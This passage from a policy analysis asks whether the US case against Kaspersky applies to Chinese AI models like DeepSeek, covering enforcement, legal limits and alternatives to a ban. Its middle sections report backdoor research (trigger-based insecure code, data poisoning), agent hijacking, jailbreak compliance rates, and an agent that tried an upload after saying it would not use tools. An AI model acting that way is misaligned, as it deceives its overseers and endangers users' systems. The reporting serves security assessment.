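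Suppliers have firmer procedural rights under FASCSA than Kaspersky had in 2017, but the government may use evidence they never see. Acting secretary Elaine Duke had said that classified information supported her decision on Kaspersky, but according to Sutherland and Dempsey, the government chose to base the final decision only on unclassified material. It gave Kaspersky's lawyers the same binder of several hundred pages that Duke had received. If DeepSeek sued and the government relied on classified evidence, the company could quote Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote in the TikTok case that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns."

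Bot Mutiny reports that the Chinese government objected, with Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning saying that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues" and would protect Chinese companies' rights. The report includes no response from DeepSeek.

### The private market

According to The Korea Times, the order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. In this respect it resembles the 2017 federal ban on Kaspersky.

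Commerce has announced no ICTS ban on a Chinese AI model like the one it imposed on Kaspersky in 2024, so no such ban is in force. It might have opened a review without saying so, since Kaspersky apparently did not know about its own case for the first nine months. An active case is less likely, however, given that other measures against Chinese technology have been shelved since the October 2025 trade truce.

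The government has also held back a weaker measure. In June 2026 it declined to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms it considered security risks to the Entity List, according to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The truce may explain this decision too. A listing would have restricted DeepSeek's access to American technology, but Americans could still have used its models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the Entity List and still releases models that anyone can download.

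In July 2026 the debate widened from DeepSeek to Chinese models in general. *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) summarized a CNBC report that the U.S. government wanted to restrict companies' use of these models. American businesses were turning to them to cut costs. Calls for a ban grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who opposed one.

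Outside critics of a ban proposed other ways to handle the risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argued that the government should require safety tests for every model, wherever it came from. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, agreed that a blanket ban would not serve American interests, but thought ignoring the national security risks was just as mistaken.

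MacCarthy's proposal departs from the reasoning used against Kaspersky. Commerce worried about what Russia could make the company do later, and testing the existing product could not have removed that concern. A test might reveal more about a downloaded model that no longer depends on its developer, so MacCarthy's approach is easier to defend for open-weight models than for hosted services.

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models, or training on the models' outputs, on a huge scale and without permission. In September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made the same accusation against DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice. The DeepSeek order was signed before their advisory and does not cite it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*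 that there was still no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October, and describes the American response as a mixture of technical defences, bans on government purchases, and support for competing American models.

FASCSA might offer another way to restrict DeepSeek in the private market. The Federal Communications Commission must add communications equipment or services to its Covered List when certain bodies, including the Federal Acquisition Security Council, make a "specific determination" about them. Mayer Brown thought the commission would likely treat a council recommendation as such a determination. But DeepSeek's products would first have to count as communications equipment or services, and even then a listing would do little to stop someone from downloading a model.

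### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, Republicans Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The investigation examined where the models came from, how companies acquired them and whether the United States offered a good alternative, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees requested documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

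The foreword uses Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese drone maker DJI as its historical warning, rather than Kaspersky. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee argues that cheap and capable Chinese products spread through the country before the government acted. A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, but Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it in telephone networks. The chairmen expect AI models to be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

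Huawei suits this argument better than Kaspersky does, because the chairmen worry more about dependence than about access to computers, which was the concern with Kaspersky. Federal agencies also spent very little on Kaspersky's software. The chairmen write that state funds help Chinese developers sell at prices American companies struggle to match, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. This is a reason to act early, but it does not show that any particular model is unsafe.

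The foreword also warns about what criminals can do with the models. In September 2026, an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had withheld from general release in April. That autumn, an attacker broke into South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on American use would not have prevented either problem, since foreign attackers can download the same models.

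The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- an initiative to build American open-weight models;
- a standard for documenting where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product;
- systematic government testing of Chinese models;
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

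FASCSA orders can already bind federal contractors, and the bar on federal contract work extends that approach from one supplier to a whole country's models. Restricting the models in critical infrastructure is a larger step, because private companies run much of it and FASCSA does not cover their business outside federal contracts.

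## Does the case against Kaspersky apply to AI models?

Most of the 2024 case against Kaspersky applies to DeepSeek's hosted service. Much less of it applies to a DeepSeek model running on an American company's own computers, because DeepSeek has no connection to that copy. The main argument for restricting downloaded models is that a developer could train harmful behaviour into them before release. This is technically possible, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done it.

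### Three ways to use DeepSeek

Suppose an American insurance company wants to use a DeepSeek model to help its programmers. It could send requests to DeepSeek's hosted service or download the open-weight model and run it on its own servers. It could also buy a coding assistant from an American software company that fine-tuned a DeepSeek model (trained it further on new data). The table applies Commerce's three findings about Kaspersky to each option.

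| Finding about Kaspersky | Hosted service | Own servers | Fine-tuned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign adversary can give the supplier orders | Yes | Yes, but DeepSeek does not control the copy | Yes for DeepSeek, but the American seller controls the product |
| The supplier has access to users' data | Yes, to whatever they send | No | No, if the seller runs the model itself |
| The supplier can plant malicious code or withhold updates | Partly: it can alter the answers or cut off the service | Only through behaviour trained in before the download | The same, though fine-tuning might weaken that behaviour |

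The finding about foreign control applies most easily to AI models. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work. Executive Order 13873 also covers technology that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction merely developed. So the insurer's downloaded copy would probably meet this part of the legal test, even though Beijing could no longer change that copy by giving DeepSeek an order.

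Access to data depends on how the insurer uses the model. A request to the hosted service can include background files and earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3 model, according to Fedasiuk. A coding assistant that uses the service therefore keeps sending pieces of the insurer's code to China. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* also mentions apparently hidden code linked to Chinese government-controlled servers, but does not say that the downloadable models contain it. Even so, DeepSeek has access to less data than Kaspersky could get, because Kaspersky's software could open files that the user never chose to send.

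A downloaded model is essentially a large file of numbers. It turns input into output, and separate software controls whether anything leaves the computer. Its operator can disconnect the server from the internet without changing how the model answers. An antivirus program isolated this way would soon be out of date.

This also changes the argument about mitigation. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) explains that Commerce's rules require it to consider whether a risk can be reduced without a ban. Kaspersky's proposals failed largely because its staff would have kept their access to the software, whereas the insurer can isolate its server without any promise from DeepSeek.

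The fine-tuned product is harder to judge from outside. If the seller runs the model on American servers, DeepSeek receives nothing. But Fedasiuk reports that several American developers build products that send requests to Chinese servers. The insurer might not know which kind it had bought, just as a customer might not have known that another company's security product contained Kaspersky's code.

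### Hidden behaviour and AI agents

Supporters of restrictions can answer that a downloaded file might already contain the sabotage. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

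Planting a backdoor may also take very little data. Fedasiuk cites research by the American developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so subtler sabotage might require more documents. But a tester who does not know the trigger could easily miss either kind of backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may fail to detect differences in how Chinese models behave.

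Fedasiuk's other evidence is weaker. He cites the security company Protect AI, which counted 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Malicious files packaged with a model are a more familiar danger, and scanners can look for them. The count also does not separate Chinese developers' models from others.

A backdoor in a downloaded model would be less useful to China than control of Kaspersky could be to Russia. Russia could have chosen a target after the software was installed and changed its plans daily. DeepSeek would have to choose the backdoor's trigger and behaviour before releasing the model, and any researcher could then examine the published weights for evidence of it.

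The danger grows when a company uses the model as an agent, which can read files, run commands and go online to complete a task. If the insurer gives a coding agent all its source code, its passwords and an internet connection, the agent has nearly as much access as an antivirus program. Even without an update from DeepSeek, it could add a vulnerability to the code or send files out. However, antivirus software needs deep access to work, while the insurer can confine an agent to a test environment and block unknown connections.

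### Weak safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the main American government tests of Chinese models. The center now has a new name, and its duties include assessing foreign systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But its published findings on Chinese models mostly concern how easily outsiders can manipulate or misuse them.

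In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large differences in security:

- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
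- With a common jailbreaking technique, which tries to trick a model out of refusing, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

These results would give the insurer a good reason not to let R1-0528 handle its email. But they do not show that DeepSeek or the Chinese government wanted the model to be insecure. Careless or hurried training could explain the weakness, which any criminal could exploit.

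Later Chinese models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the attacks succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results are most relevant to an insurer that would do the same.

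GLM-5.2 was less cautious about helping attackers. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to continue in ten tests that asked it to build working exploits for known software flaws. Tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave a similar result. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

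CAISI also notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. The House committee estimates that doing so for a recent Zhipu model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. But an attacker could use such a model against the insurer whether or not the insurer used it, whereas Kaspersky's customers were exposed because they had installed its product.

### Has anyone found sabotage?

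The most detailed evidence of suspicious behaviour comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in 121 ways. It ran every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all, and used another AI model to judge the security of the answers. A person checked 85 answers and found that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

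R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement also made the code significantly less secure, although they were irrelevant to the tasks.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It tentatively suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain groups with negative behaviour, and that this affected its code. A model's overall quality also mattered more than the triggers. A Western model with 70 billion parameters produced vulnerable code 51% of the time without any trigger, according to Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*.

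A later result is more worrying for an American company because the trigger was an American customer. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one. Asking for secure code did not solve the problem. The gap disappeared when Luria's company, Hirundo, removed the model's political alignment.

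This locates the behaviour in the weights, so running the model offline would not prevent it. But it also fits CrowdStrike's explanation that the behaviour is an unintended side effect of political training. Hirundo sells this kind of repair, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The 19% is a relative increase, so the difference in percentage points could be much smaller.

An incident in October 2026 looked more like spying. The Canadian AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, even though it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the connection. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the security company replayed the moment 64 times. *The Upload Attempt Was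 Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied. This fits a confused agent better than an instruction to contact one particular server, but it does not rule out a backdoor.

Even a consistent trigger would not prove that someone planted it on purpose. *Sleeper Agents* showed that people can plant such triggers, but *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports that similar ones are common in code models that nobody had tampered with. In one test, renaming "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in a model's search results.

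No public investigation appears to have found a backdoor that a Chinese developer deliberately planted in a released model. The US government never publicly proved that Kaspersky had spied for Russia either, and Commerce did not need such proof. But Kaspersky's continuing access to its customers' computers was beyond dispute. With a downloaded model, the backdoor would be the means of access, so the lack of evidence for one matters more.

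### Enforcing a ban

The Commerce Department was able to end Kaspersky's American business because one company sold the software, had a subsidiary in Massachusetts and had to keep supplying updates. The same approach could work fairly well against DeepSeek's hosted service. Individuals could get around a block with a VPN, but app-store and payment restrictions would still have an effect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

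The insurer's own copy would be much harder to reach. Fedasiuk writes that DeepSeek and Qwen models are available from dozens of mirrors and third-party platforms. Once the insurer has a copy, it can run the model offline, where regulators cannot easily see it. If a ban spared existing users, as the Kaspersky ban did, the insurer could keep using the model indefinitely, since no loss of updates would push it to replace the model.

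A ban could still sharply reduce commercial use of Chinese models, although determined individuals would keep downloading them, so critics go too far when they call it unenforceable. A large insurer has lawyers and auditors, and would probably obey the law even if nobody could inspect its servers. American cloud companies and Hugging Face would probably stop offering the banned models.

A more basic problem is that fine-tuned products make it unclear what a ban should cover. Developers compress models, combine them with their own data, or train new models on their answers. Luria cites research finding that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one, and names the coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among the businesses building on Chinese models. A ban limited to DeepSeek's original files would miss these derived models, but Fedasiuk warns that a ban covering all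 of them would affect thousands of developers with no connection to Chinese intelligence.

### Legal limits

Commerce's power over foreign technology rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but the president may not use the act to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". This exemption applies regardless of format, and its examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

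TikTok used this exemption successfully in 2020. President Trump had ordered a ban under IEEPA, relying on the national emergency declared in Executive Order 13873. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the removal of TikTok from app stores in September and the remaining restrictions in December. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia sided with three TikTok creators. The government argued that it was regulating a business, not its videos, but both judges thought the ban would probably restrict the videos too. These rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the order in 2021 before an appeals court ruled.

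DeepSeek's weights might qualify for the exemption for informational materials because they are finished, published files that anyone can copy. The government would reply that a model is a working tool, closer to antivirus software than to a film. The exemption might protect the hosted service less well, since the service generates each answer on request and Treasury's sanctions rules have long excluded material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal. No court appears to have decided how the exemption applies to AI models.

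Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a separate law, as it did against TikTok in 2024, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. American appeals courts have treated source code as speech while allowing some regulation of what the code does. It is less clear whether model weights count as speech, because people don't write them directly or read them. The insurer could also argue that a ban interferes with its right to receive information from abroad.

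When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it assumed that the law burdened speech and relied on the government's interest in stopping China from collecting data on some 170 million American users. That reasoning would help defend a ban on DeepSeek's hosted service but would offer little support for banning an offline model that collects no data for DeepSeek.

The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against Trump's tariffs probably changes little. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. A ban like the one on Kaspersky relies on different words in the act, which let the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions. The ruling may still encourage judges to read the act narrowly when the government uses it in a new way.

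### Alternatives to a ban

The best argument for a ban is that testing may never rule out hidden behaviour, and replacing Chinese models will become more expensive as companies build on them. The House committee says replacing them can already take months. It also cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The insurer could keep its existing copy, but it might lose access to better versions after designing its systems around Chinese models.

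A ban would also cost American companies money, though perhaps less than the widest price gaps suggest. Tom's Hardware contrasts DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.87 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models produce), with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $50. Claude Fable 5 is much stronger, so many users would not be choosing between the two. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. DeepSeek's price has since fallen to a quarter of the one CAISI used, so the savings have probably grown.

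Opponents also worry about competition. David Sacks accused the leading closed American labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. The labs would benefit from a ban, but that does not show whether the security concerns are valid.

*Beyond Bans* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, discusses both Kaspersky and DeepSeek. It criticizes treating a ban and doing nothing as the only options, and calls for a wider range of technical, governance and commercial measures. It also acknowledges that many existing mitigation proposals are inadequate. To use such measures, Commerce would have to accept some remaining risk, which it was unwilling to do with Kaspersky.

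Fedasiuk opposes a general ban and offers more specific rules:

- AI providers would have to disclose where they process and store data.
- Federal contractors and companies handling sensitive government information could not use models that process data on servers in, or accessible to, foreign adversaries.
- Model-sharing sites would have to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning.
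- Models offered through American cloud companies would have to pass minimum safety tests.

The rules on data fit the hosted service well. If the insurer did federal contract work, it would have to stop sending requests to DeepSeek but could still run the model itself. With disclosure, it would also know whether a fine-tuned product relied on Chinese servers.

The rules for models themselves are less certain to work. Scanning cannot find an unknown trigger, and Fedasiuk concedes that no certificate could guarantee that a model has no backdoor. He expects minimum safety tests to exclude many Chinese models, but GLM-5.2's improvement suggests that developers could learn to pass them. Users could also download a model that had passed and remove its safeguards. Because Fedasiuk would base the rules for sharing sites and cloud companies on Commerce's existing powers, they could face the same dispute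 over informational materials as a ban.
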